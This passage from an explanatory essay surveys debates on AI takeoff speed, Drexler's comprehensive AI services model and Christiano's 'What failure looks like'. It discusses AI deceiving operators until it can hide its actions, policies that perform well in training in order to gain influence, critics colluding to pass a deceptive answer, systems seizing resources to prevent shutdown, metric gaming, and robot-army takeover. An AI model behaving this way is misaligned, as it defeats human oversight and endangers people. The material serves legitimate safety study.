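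A related idea is that AI might cross a threshold of universality, beyond which it can keep learning without limit. Christiano answered that designers will give up speed or spend more to obtain such a valuable property, so universal systems will appear early, while they are still weak. Yudkowsky found this quite plausible but did not think it established a slow takeoff, because a weak universal system that excites its developers may soon receive a hundred times more computing power, and nothing in the argument guarantees four years of orderly growth first.

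Their dispute over self-improvement has the same form. Christiano wrote that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. He asked when AI would first double the combined productivity of human researchers and their AI tools. After that, the pace might double again in six months, and then in three. Growth would become very fast, but through stages that people could observe. AI should overtake human researchers at about the time its rate of improvement matches theirs. He saw no reason why the first system to overtake people who take a year to double their ability should be one that doubles its own every ten seconds.

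Yudkowsky thought feedback loops don't behave this way, and used a nuclear reactor as his example. Each neutron that splits an atom releases others, which may split more atoms. If 1,000 neutrons give rise to 999 in the next generation, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 generations practically nothing remains. If they give rise to 1,001, there are about 22,000 times as many neutrons after the same number of generations. Because such a small difference in a feedback loop can have such a large effect, mediocre self-improvement might come first by only a month, or by an hour.

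Alexander was not convinced by the comparison, because AI development has no equivalent of the neutrons that go to waste. An AI system keeps its last improvement, so any system that can reliably improve itself will eventually get far, and the question is how long each step takes. He also noted that junior researchers already do much of a laboratory's work without being able to do the professor's part. It seems possible for AI to contribute in the same way, with human researchers gradually needing to do less. The reactor shows that small differences in input can produce huge differences in output, but it gives no reason to think that AI development is close to a point where this would happen.

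Christiano himself accepted one way self-improvement could lead to a hard takeoff. If people refused to use AI for AI research, or could not, while its abilities kept growing, and then one day started, years of unused progress would take effect at once.

### Thresholds in the world

Even smooth progress in ability could have sudden effects. A boat can improve steadily, for example, but it cannot reach the next island until it passes some threshold. AI Impacts gave an economic answer. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres a second, and manufacturers could so far reach only 100. They would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to pass the threshold. The first such gun would then be much better but also much more expensive, so value for money would rise less abruptly than speed. The group cited nuclear weapons as a possible case,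 since they were a leap in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in destruction per dollar.

This reasoning assumes that people know where the threshold is and want to cross it. In Yudkowsky's most telling counterexample, an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has reason to wait, because they would catch it, while one that can hide everything can act. A tiny improvement in its ability to conceal can therefore change its behaviour completely. Nobody is paying for that improvement, and market activity gives no warning of it. This is another example of the treacherous turn, and it does not require a jump in intelligence.

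Regulation could hide gradual progress as well. Yudkowsky believed that rules and bureaucracy held back housing, medicine and transport much more than a shortage of ideas did. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good if approval takes years. So AI might become very capable in the laboratory and barely affect output until one system no longer needs permission. Christiano expected AI to be useful for factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips too, and thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build. He said that current AI takes a long time to put to use, very powerful AI will take little time, and there will be something in between.

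### World output and the point of no return

Yudkowsky forecast that world growth would stay around 5% until everyone died. He could therefore hold that takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition while caring very little about the definition. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, had already made the same point more generally in December 2020, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that what matters to people who want to prevent a catastrophe is the point of no return, after which they can do little to reduce the risk, and that this point could well come before growth accelerates.

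Economic output lags behind power because firms have to adopt a technology, retrain workers and build equipment before its effects show up in national accounts. An AI system that is very good at hacking, research or political persuasion might not need to wait for any of that. Suppose AI systems in a few laboratories gain control of the next generation of AI, and the economy starts to boom three years later. This may be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though the long boom would begin only after it was too late for humans to respond.

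One reader of the post suggested watching the share prices of companies such as Google, because investors might bid them up in expectation of future profits while output was still normal. Such a rise can warn of profits, but not necessarily of a loss of control.

Kokotajlo's objection weakens the reassurance a slow takeoff might offer more than it weakens Christiano's view of technology. AI can improve gradually without changing world output, and the output-based definition would then classify that gradual progress as a fast takeoff. Christiano did not insist on output as the measure. When Yudkowsky complained in later comments that smooth trend lines are a poor guide to the abilities that matter, Christiano offered to predict gradual change in jobs, revenue or any benchmark then in use, and asked Yudkowsky to name a better measure.

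Nobody has a good measure for predicting when AI will develop its first dangerous ability. The writer Gwern Branwen illustrated the difficulty with the language models of the time. Their accuracy at predicting text had improved along a fairly regular curve, but nobody could tell from the curve at what point a model would become useful for a new task.

### The record to 2026

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find near-term events on which they disagreed, because Yudkowsky also expected steady progress until shortly before the end. The debate moved its audience toward Yudkowsky. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Christiano's version of slow takeoff a 69% chance, about four points less than before the debate. In a small survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median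 moved from 5 to 7.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually stated different odds that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky above 16%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems, and the contest's graders confirmed a gold-level score of 35 out of 42.

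Yudkowsky had given the event at least twice the probability that Christiano had. Their forecasts did not follow purely from their theories of takeoff. If they had, the result would move an undecided observer from 50% to about 67% in Yudkowsky's favour. The way AI got to gold looks more like Christiano's picture, because a slightly worse version came first. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Both men had thought the result unlikely, so the clearest lesson is that progress was faster than either expected.

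Broader measurements also show acceleration. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Growth that gets faster over two years is roughly what Christiano predicted. It does not rule out the sudden jump that Yudkowsky predicted, because he never claimed that progress before the jump would be uneven.

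Christiano was right to expect a stage in which AI does a substantial part of AI research but not all of it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact share should be treated with some caution. But the share rose so quickly that this stage may not last long.

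Investment has also supported Christiano's view. In the 2021 chat, he described a world with trillions of dollars in AI research and revenue before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky answered that it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for that year, 77% more than in 2025. Much of this pays for buildings and chips, so it is not directly comparable to Christiano's research figure, but it is far more than a small group with a neglected prototype would spend.

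AI has so far had little visible effect on world output. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2025 put global growth for the year at 3.2%, a pace at which output doubles in about 22 years. Christiano thought it very likely that output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. That has not happened yet, but his prediction has not failed, because his definition sets no date. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo would also expect ordinary growth at this stage, and they would not take it as a sign of safety.

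### Who holds the advantage if takeoff is slow

On Christiano's account, the leading project's rivals will have systems nearly as good as its own, so it loses the easiest way to gain an advantage over them. In that case, AI systems and their owners could hold great power, spread across many firms and states. AI Impacts likewise considered a large jump arguably necessary for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo disagreed, arguing elsewhere that a single winner could emerge even from a slow takeoff.

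Even if all of this is true, AI systems could still have an advantage over humanity. Humans could lose control through years of investment and deployment, much as in Sotala's gradual takeover. Yudkowsky held to the older view, in which one system jumps ahead and defeats both its rivals and humanity.

A slow takeoff gives humans more opportunities to reverse course if they recognise the danger while they can still affect the outcome. Christiano's definition is based on the order in which economic changes happen, so meeting it doesn't establish that humans still have time to act.

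## Drexler's AI services model, 2019

Christiano's forecast of a slow takeoff was about the pace of AI progress and left open whether the most capable AI would be an agent with goals of its own, as in Bostrom's scenario. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought it did not have to be. He was a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute, and from late 2016 he circulated a series of documents that the institute published in January 2019 as one long report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler (2019) argued that AI could come to outperform humans at every task without anyone building a superintelligent agent. The ability would lie in a large collection of services, each of which does a limited job. He called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

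### From single tasks to general ability

A service in this sense delivers a limited result, with limited resources, in a limited time. Translation is the standard example. In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) observed that a superhuman translator would need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human motives, but would still only turn one string of characters into another. After returning a translation, it does nothing until the next text arrives.

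He also thought that people use the word "intelligence" for both the ability to learn, as in a child, and the ability to solve hard problems, as in an expert. Machine learning developers routinely separate the two. They train a system and then put it to work with its learning switched off, so it can be very good at its job but unable to learn another one.

The collection of AI services grows because AI gradually takes over the work of AI research. Drexler reasons that AI will make it possible to automate human tasks one after another, and that AI research consists of such tasks. Designing a training algorithm, writing a benchmark and laying out a chip are separate jobs, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. By 2017 researchers were already using machine learning to find better designs for neural networks. In a talk, Drexler recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling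 him that choosing the settings for a training run would always take human judgment. He said a DeepMind paper then showed an automated method doing it better than people.

Better tools would help build better tools, so progress could become as fast as in Bostrom's intelligence explosion without any system having to rewrite itself. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo saw a parallel with Drexler's earlier field, where Drexler had come to promote precise manufacturing instead of machines that copy themselves.

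One of the services builds new services. When someone needs a task done that no existing service can do, it trains a new system or combines several existing ones. Together, the services can therefore take on any task, although no single service can. Drexler says that "comprehensive" in his term serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

Some of the services will be agents, such as self-driving cars, which have to plan and act. Drexler expects people to want many such systems, but he sees no need for an all-purpose agent that improves itself and pursues open-ended goals in the world.

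Drexler uses Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis to explain why services would not seek power. If great intelligence can go with almost any goal, it can also go with one that expires in two seconds. A translation system with such a goal gains nothing from acquiring factories or preventing its shutdown next year, because its task will be long over by then. Training it hard for speed and quality should also remove any effort that does not help it translate. Rohin Shah's summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, compares this to optimising a racing car and a bus for their separate purposes, which does not produce a generally capable vehicle.

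The argument is strongest when applied to a single service. Drexler accepts that an economy full of AI services would keep accumulating resources and improving its technology, much as the world economy does today. He denies that this would amount to having a will, but says that interactions among services might produce agent-like behaviour and that the conditions for avoiding it need more study.

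### A cancer treatment, step by step

Drexler responds to an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer without harming the patient might steal resources, cover the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answers that nobody has to give the whole job to a single system. Medical research consists of very different activities, from modelling cells to allocating money, and developers would automate them separately.

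Drexler's account of medical research, combined with his scheme for design work, shows roughly how a new treatment would be developed. Funding bodies first choose what to support, helped by services that compare proposals on their technical merits and likely effects on people. A researcher then describes the desired treatment in ordinary language. One service turns the conversation into an informal description, and another turns that into technical requirements, which the researcher can correct. Other systems generate candidates, simulate them, score them against the requirements and try again. Competing systems look for side effects and failures that the first ones missed. Physicians, patients and regulators decide about trials and clinical use, and other services monitor the treatment once it is available.

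People set the overall aim in this process and make the decisions with serious consequences. No component has the goal of eliminating cancer from the world. Drexler regards human oversight as part of the job, since the purpose is to give people what they want and the law often requires approval anyway. An AI system that has learned from news, fiction, law and advice columns could help by predicting which plans people would object to and bringing those to their attention.

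Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the report, guessed that human checks might delay a cure by hours or perhaps months compared with an unsupervised agent. He thought most people would accept the delay for lower risk, but the example unsettled him because it was close to a real temptation.

Drexler chose war as an example in his talk because it is a harder case. AI systems will control missiles and vehicles in combat because people react too slowly. Strategy leaves more time, so a commander could ask for several plans that weigh damage to enemy forces, civilian deaths and international opinion differently, and then choose one. Leaders also like to keep their power, and in the report Drexler concludes that competition gives them little reason to hand over strategic decisions: "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options."

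Sotala had imagined managers who keep formal authority but no longer dare to go against the machine's advice. Drexler's answer to the problem of speed brings his model close to this. He writes that a leader under time pressure could glance at a menu of presumably excellent options and follow a gut feeling. Someone who chooses in seconds from plans that only AI systems can evaluate still has a veto, but it is much less clear that this person controls the strategy.

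### Supercapabilities and superpowers

Drexler thinks Bostrom's term "superpower" makes it easy to confuse how good a system is with how much better it is than everyone else's. He uses "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards. A superpower requires a supercapability and no comparable rival.

Suppose an AI system can find and exploit software flaws a thousand times faster than the best human teams. This supercapability gives it a superpower if only such teams defend the world's software, but not if banks, armies and power companies already use equally good systems to find and repair their flaws. High intelligence makes supercapabilities very likely, but whether they give a system superpowers depends on what others have built by then.

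Drexler's model does not rule out Bostrom's premise. Drexler says that automated AI research could put the leader of a race far ahead of the second contender, and that the leader could then gain a decisive strategic advantage. Exclusive tools that help build better tools might concentrate capability in one organisation. A LessWrong reader imagined the United States making a secret advance in computer hardware, so that no other country could run its AI software even if the software leaked. A government in that position could dominate its rivals with AI services alone, without any AI system having escaped human control.

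### The well-prepared world

Drexler thinks that good enough AI services could help build a superintelligent agent, and that somebody will probably build one unless others actively prevent it. But the agent would enter a world that already has superintelligent services. He argues that a well-prepared world need not be vulnerable to the agent, even if nobody has worked out how to give it acceptable goals.

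In the preparation Drexler describes, some AI systems first devise attacks and others devise defences, in simulations that deliberately favour the attackers. Governments or other defenders then deploy the successful defences with far more resources than they seem to need. They also monitor what untrusted actors could physically do, for instance by tracking their equipment and materials, and step in before a threat develops. The agent may remain hostile, but it never gets the chance to build an overwhelming force.

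Commenting on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why there would be time to prepare superintelligent defences, since services able to design them could probably also help design a superintelligent agent. Someone might build one immediately, perhaps hoping to take over the world before the defences were ready. Shah suspected Drexler would reply that a hastily built agent would not be much more capable than all the services together. Dai objected that ordinary defences would then be enough, and Drexler would not need to describe special preparations. Dai's best guess was that Drexler expected agents to require conceptual breakthroughs that services did not. Shah said one reason to think so was that the training methods of the time all produced systems that optimise over a limited period.

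Dai's objection seriously weakens this part of the model. Drexler gives good reasons why services *can* come before agents, but the defence also requires a long enough interval between them and governments that use that time. McCluskey likewise thought that one of the weakest parts of the analysis was its claim that relatively responsible organisations should be well ahead of everyone else. Drexler's own estimate that existing supercomputers may exceed the brain's processing power makes such a lead harder to believe, because it suggests that many groups could have the necessary hardware.

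Drexler also notes that weapons for defence can usually be used to attack, so one country's preparations may frighten others and set off an arms race. He imagines impartial, purely defensive security systems, but leaves open how powerful states would agree to them. The LessWrong reader suggested that equal capability would make the world less stable if every government's strategy service advised that whoever struck first was certain to win.

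### Why diverse systems might not collude

In Drexler's plan, AI systems check one another's work. Critics of such plans reply that superintelligent systems might collude, and that a system assigned to check another might approve its deceptive answer and help it escape. If so, adding more systems would not help, because the new ones would collude too.

Drexler answers that collusion is easiest among a few similar actors who share a history and objectives, deal with each other repeatedly, see what the others do, and all know that these conditions hold. It is also easier when it can survive some members refusing to join. Developers can arrange the opposite of each condition. They can have several different systems propose answers and train others to find faults, so that one honest critic can spoil a deception. They can also use fixed copies that remember nothing from earlier problems, and give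 each system only the information its task requires. Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to do much of this, since competing proposals and independent reviews produce better answers.

The benefit of using many critics depends on how independent they are. Suppose each of ten critics has a 20% chance of detecting a deceptive answer. The probability that at least one detects it is about 89% if their chances are independent, but only 20% if all ten have exactly the same blind spots. Ten copies of one model may be much closer to the second case. Later writers on AI systems as a group took up this problem.

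Drexler argues that superintelligent systems should conclude that colluding is too risky. If they were clever enough to work out one another's existence and coordinate without communicating, as some people assume, he says they would also work out that some of the others are unlike them and have the job of exposing them. His argument is persuasive as advice on how to build a set of question-answering systems. It is much less reassuring about systems that companies deploy with long memories, shared training and open channels to one another, because he says these conditions make collusion easy.

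### Would agents outcompete services?

Ngo agreed with much of the forecast. He expected AI services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. A service might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do. He was less convinced about what would come afterwards. He thought powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, but that it would be difficult to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

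The second half of the dilemma concerns tasks that are hard to divide among services. To write his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. He could not see which service would hold it or how that service would pass it to one that writes essays. An AI system might well have separate modules, but if people have to specify each module's role and understand how it communicates with the others, the system will probably lose to one that learns its own internal organisation. Researchers had already found that training a whole system at once often worked better than assembling hand-designed parts.

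Combining services for new tasks also requires a broad understanding of the world. Ngo worried about the service that does the combining, because it would need to plan far ahead and direct all the others. If it acquired goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. He guessed that Drexler would want to divide this service into limited ones too, which again raises the question of whether services divided this way can compete.

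Drexler replied to the general point in emails that Shah published with permission. He thought agents seem more flexible and efficient only because people do not consider what happens inside them. An agent that designs aircraft must still interpret the request, generate designs and test them. Shah accepted that people overlook much of this internal work, but still expected integrated systems to replace modular ones gradually, task by task, as computing power, data and model capacity grew.

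Shah also argued that a system can be integrated and opaque without having long-term goals. He thought it reasonable to predict that integrated systems would still specialise in limited tasks, though he worried that training might give them hidden goals. On this view, Drexler could be right that no agent would plan to take over the world even if he was wrong that AI systems would be modular.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) raised three doubts about whether intelligence and agency can be kept apart. First, some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, offer few past examples to learn from and seem to need common sense. Second, if developers tried to teach common sense by training AI systems in simulated worlds, agents might turn out easier to produce than services. Third, people think partly by acting, for example when they decide which book to read or whose advice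 to seek. In answer to the first doubt, Drexler had granted that some services will need broad knowledge and the ability to learn as they go, but he thought they could have these without becoming agents. Alexander remained undecided, though he suspected that if services are less effective than agents, people will eventually feel pressure to build agents.

Competition could also remove the humans from a system that started out as services. If a chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy one AI system suggests or on the way another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. Its owners may join the systems together and tell them to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this is dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. That is a large concession, because it means ordinary business decisions could turn limited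 services into an agent with an open-ended goal.

Ngo therefore advised most technical researchers to keep working on agents. He assumed that agents would eventually overtake services, that global agreements would not stop people from building them, and that they were much more likely than services to cause a catastrophe. For example, cutting a 50% risk from agents by a tenth would lower the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, slightly more than the 4.5 points from cutting a 5% risk from services by nine tenths. He held this view less firmly than his others.

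Drexler was more worried about what people would do with AI. He listed services that help criminals, surveillance that threatens privacy, and entertainment so appealing that it harms the people who enjoy it. Competition makes some of this worse, since developers who depend on demand for their systems' advice will profit from advice that flatters. Dai thought the word "misuse" left out an important risk, that well-meaning people may also do harm if AI gives them powerful new technologies faster than they can understand the consequences. A service that forecasts such consequences would help, but Dai doubted that anyone could train one, because there are so few comparable cases in history.

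### One general model, many services

Drexler's readers mostly pictured a world of specialised programs. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years after the report, found that the report had neglected foundation models, large models that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. According to the post, the report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for every task in the economy. In a comment on the post, one reader went further and argued that AI was heading towards one huge system that acts as a single entity.

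Drexler made a similar correction four years after publication. He wrote that he had expected specialised systems, but language models had shown that a single general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought his abstract model still fitted well, because developers adapt general models to particular roles. But he conceded that language models significantly weakened his argument that a unified system would be needlessly complicated, and that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. He also noted that a language model has no fixed goals but can play the part of a dangerous agent if someone prompts it to. He still knew of no persuasive reason to build powerful unified agents, and he expected irresponsible or malicious people to be the main threat.

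The evidence from 2026 supports Drexler on the automation of AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads a growing share of the company's AI research, which is roughly the kind of piecemeal change he predicted. But a single general model is doing this work, by planning and acting. METR has also measured general models completing ever longer tasks themselves. Ngo and Shah were therefore closer to the truth about what kind of system would prevail.

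The worst fears about agents were not necessarily right. When a company sets a general model to repair a program and the model stops once the program works, it has provided a service in Drexler's sense, even if it behaved as an agent along the way. The protection comes from the limits on the task, and it weakens as the task gets longer. Extra computers and ways to avoid interruption are of little use to a system with a minute to finish, but they may be very useful to one with six months. McCluskey suggested that if developers find they must give their systems broad goals to compete, this would be a warning sign that something has gone wrong with the services model.

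Drexler has kept his main idea. In *AI Prospects*, an introduction to his essays that he updated in June 2025, he still describes general AI as a set of extensible capabilities and as more malleable than the entity people had feared. He also writes that competition narrows near-term choices.

### Unequal capability and poor preparation

In Drexler's model, the people and organisations that command the AI services hold the advantage, possibly over rivals whose services are much worse. An AI system gains an advantage over humanity only if someone builds or assembles an agent that existing defences cannot contain, or if owners connect their services and stop making the decisions themselves. The advantage can come from a lead in automated research or from delegation under competitive pressure.

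Takeover remains possible, but it requires a large inequality in capability and a badly prepared world as well as superintelligence. Bostrom's sudden jump could create the inequality, and if Dai is right about the timing, there may be no chance to prepare. Humans can reverse course as long as they can judge the options, withdraw a service and replace it with another. Drexler gives good reasons for them to want to keep that ability, but he does not show that they will be able to keep it under competition.

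## Christiano's "What failure looks like", 2019

In Drexler's model, people stay in charge as long as they can judge what their AI services offer them. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), published two months after Drexler's report, described how they might lose that ability. In Part I, AI systems become extremely good at producing measurable results, and society slowly loses its ability to steer towards anything else. In Part II, training produces systems that seek influence, and humans lose control abruptly. Christiano thought failure would probably not match the familiar image of a powerful, malicious AI system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity.

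Christiano described what would happen if nobody solved intent alignment, though he did not think this failure was the most likely outcome. He also assumed that AI would spread widely through the economy before things went wrong. If takeoff was fast enough, he expected events to look more like the familiar image of an AI takeover, with the same basic problems arising inside a single AI laboratory.

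### Part I: getting what people measure

Trial and error works well for any goal that people can measure quickly. In Christiano's example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep what works, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for an action that will win his vote. Neither method helps Bob find out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, which requires understanding why a choice will turn out well. Machine learning makes the search for effective persuasion far more powerful, because a system can test an enormous number of strategies, but it does much less to help Bob judge whether he should vote for Alice.

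For example, suppose a school buys tutoring software to help its pupils learn and judges it by their test scores. At first the scores rise because the pupils know more. A stronger program may raise them more easily by drilling the format of the test, or by sending weak pupils messages that make them stay at home on test day. The head teacher notices and adds a rule about attendance, but the next version raises scores in some way that is harder to spot. Eventually the school needs a second AI system to check the first, and judges that system by how few parents complain.

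Christiano expected the same thing to happen across society. Companies would at first profit by giving customers something of value, and later mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. When investors wanted to change the world with their money, their advisers would mislead them into believing they had.

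For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the system became more complicated, people would be unable to work out the repairs by reasoning and would have to use trial and error, which would again aim at something measurable. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals would work against any large attempt at reform. People might never agree that things had gone wrong, because many really would be getting richer, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether the new world was good or bad. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

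In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano described how this might feel. He imagined a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and finds that nothing ever happens. The person still owns everything on paper, but can't find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible.

Several readers of the post asked what was new. Zvi Mowshowitz thought Part I read like a description of the present. Tobias Baumann pointed out that human organisations also chase whatever is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure too. Christiano replied that much of machine learning consists of trying many things and doing more of what works, so he expected it to favour measurable goals in practice, though AI in general need not. *What can the principal-agent literature tell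 us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) reports a historical doubt from Ben Garfinkel, who noted that people have relied on increasingly indirect measures since the industrial revolution and pursued them ever harder, yet life has mostly improved.

Garfinkel's observation is strong evidence against the idea that imperfect measures are enough to ruin a society. But human reasoning was the most powerful available throughout that period, so people could usually see when a measure had stopped working. Part I depends on people losing that advantage. Rohin Shah thought they might keep it, since AI systems could also improve human reasoning. This would help a great deal if developers can train systems to inform people and not just convince them. The first example in Christiano's list of easy and hard things to measure was that convincing people is easier to measure than informing them.

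### Part II: systems that seek influence

The systems in the school example still pursue test scores. In Part II, some systems pursue something else and score well because doing so helps them get it. Developers train a modern AI system by starting with a network that performs badly and adjusting it many times, keeping the changes that improve its score. Christiano calls the network's learned behavior a policy. Once training reaches policies that understand the world well, it may produce one that seeks influence. That policy will also score well, because systems with good scores get deployed and trusted, which gives them influence.

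Four years later, a reader asked whether this was circular, since training rewards good scores rather than influence. Christiano replied with the example of a competent policy that wants many paperclips in the distant future. Such a policy can work out that it should do well in training now so that it is still around later. It then does well, and training keeps it, even if nobody rewards its desire for paperclips or knows about it.

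Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. They could be common, because very many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But developers modify successful policies gradually, so a system may learn to do roughly the right thing while it is still too simple for influence-seeking to improve its scores. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear if nobody worked to prevent it. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried seriously to prevent it.

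Once such systems exist, they are hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain responsibility. People can test whether a system is really honest only while they understand more than the system does. After that they need automated tests, and the systems that run those tests are produced by the same kind of training.

In the early years, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful. They earn money for their owners, give sensible advice and try to make people happy. Now and then one fails badly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources to prevent its own shutdown. People understand the danger in general but not its size, and reducing it is expensive. Christiano added that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may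 never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into doing more.

Christiano feared a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail at once. Suppose a country relies on 1,000 systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in any month. If the failures are independent, about ten systems fail each month, and the other 990 keep things running. Now suppose all 1,000 share a flaw that appears only under rare conditions, which arise in one month out of a hundred. The average is still ten failures a month, but there are none for about eight years, and then all 1,000 systems fail at once.

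In Christiano's story, the failures come when people have become too dependent on AI to recover from them. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few systems to go wrong. Those failures put the other systems in less familiar conditions, so they begin to fail too, and frightened people make things worse. The influence-seeking systems now have a reason to stop cooperating, because they gain more from controlling what comes after the collapse than from staying on good terms with human institutions.

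Something similar could happen in a business. Suppose the owner of a chain of shops depends on a bookkeeper, a stock manager and a head of security, all of whom would steal if they could get away with it. For ten years they do excellent work, because it earns them trust and because each would report the others. Then a flood destroys the head office and its records. Without any common plan, the stock manager sells a van full of goods, the bookkeeper realises nobody is checking and empties an account, and the head of security sees that the business is finished and leaves with the cash. The owner can call the police and hire new staff. After Christiano's catastrophe, however, the police would be part of the failure, and the influence-seeking systems would probably be too sophisticated to remove.

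Christiano also allowed for a version without any visible collapse. Military leaders might give an order and find that nobody carries it out. They would try to respond, but their response would depend on the same AI systems.

Several readers recognised Bostrom's treacherous turn in Part II. Zack M. Davis described it as the classic turn carried out piecemeal, by different systems across society. Daniel Kokotajlo matched its stages to Bostrom's. Systems gain influence by doing well on tests, later find that they have more to gain from a catastrophe, and finally stop obeying. In Christiano's setting, unlike Bostrom's, no system has to become superintelligent in secret, because people have already put AI systems in charge of the things that matter.

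### Shulman and the robot armies

Christiano's story seemed much milder than Bostrom's to some readers. In the discussion under the post, Carl Shulman wrote that Christiano's phrasing systematically misled people into thinking that no robot armies would seize control of the world. Shulman argued that by the time of the catastrophe, every army worth having would consist of robots. AI systems with bad goals would control or build these armies and take everything humans owned, and humans could not stop them even if they were united.

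His evidence was a Vox article in which Dylan Matthews wrote that Part I described human irrelevance, not exactly extinction. Matthews also took "influence" to mean social influence, such as a founder's ability to win over investors, and concluded that machine learning would produce programs that are very good at influencing people. Shulman explained that Christiano meant something closer to natural selection. Systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, so they spread unless someone removes them. They come into conflict with humans when they can gain from it.

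Christiano agreed that Vox had made this mistake. He considered control of the military a central example of influence, but saw that the word did not bring it to mind. He had chosen "influence" over "power" because it was more specific and less likely to start a debate about what power is. He thought Vox had done better with Part I, and said Part II "really is more like *Terminator*."

Christiano agreed with Shulman that robot armies are important to Part II, but he did not want to centre the story on them. He expected failure to come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because AI systems have easier ways to win than a clean war. People who imagined such a war might think that unity and stability would save them, when these would only buy time. Shulman accepted that AI systems might act earlier, against a divided humanity, but replied that they would still end up controlling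 the means of force, and that readers need to know the outcome as well as the path to it. Christiano conceded that readers had misunderstood the end state and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement.

Christiano disagreed more about Part I. He thought people could probably build systems that really do avoid killing anyone, for instance by training them to take actions whose results would look acceptable on video. The videos would still look fine after society had gone off course, because seeing the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for humans. He worried that people who think of AI safety as keeping robots from killing everyone would settle for solutions he considered obviously inadequate.

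Shulman reminded Christiano that he had written about an AI that earns good ratings by secretly tampering with the camera. Christiano answered that such tampering would usually leave signs along the way that a weaker AI could recognise, so training could discourage it for a long time, though not forever. He also thought they might be imagining different kinds of failure. Someone who expects things to go well, as he did, will see the most realistic failures as near misses in which people avoid the crudest mistakes, while someone who expects things to go badly will picture failures in which nobody came close to success.

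Christiano then accepted much of Shulman's criticism. He agreed that technological change would be so fast by the time things went badly wrong that a robot takeover would soon follow, perhaps within about a year. He conceded that this made Part I misleading and pointed to its last sentence, which describes human values as one force among many when civilisation spreads through the stars. He had focused on the earlier period because it contains people's last chances to prevent disaster, and he wrote that it is far too late once robot armies are killing everyone. He also wanted his account of that period to hold up whatever readers believed about the explosive growth that might follow.

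Shulman doubted that the world could stay in an intermediate state for long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI systems will immediately use them to build better-aligned ones and to undo the kind of manipulation described in Part I. If people have lost the power to undo it, they will go on to lose nearly all control over the future. He could imagine one lasting mixture, in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army remain under human control.

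Shulman's argument for a quick recovery depends on how people would use imperfect AI to improve AI. A reader, SoerenMind, pointed out that systems that are only somewhat aligned may aim at the wrong target when asked to solve alignment. People could safely use only the answers they could check, and if they could check that much, supervising the systems would have been fairly easy in the first place. This is a good reply, and it makes Part I more plausible than Shulman allowed. It does not affect his other claim, that a society that can no longer correct its AI systems will probably not keep any important power for long.

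Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether an army was necessary, since AI systems might take over mostly by persuasion and remove humans afterwards, or have humans do most of the fighting. Shulman's point also holds in her version, because the AI systems still end up controlling any force that matters. The impression Shulman wanted to correct persisted. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* still cited the original wording of Christiano's post as having led journalists to think a sudden or violent takeover was fairly unlikely.

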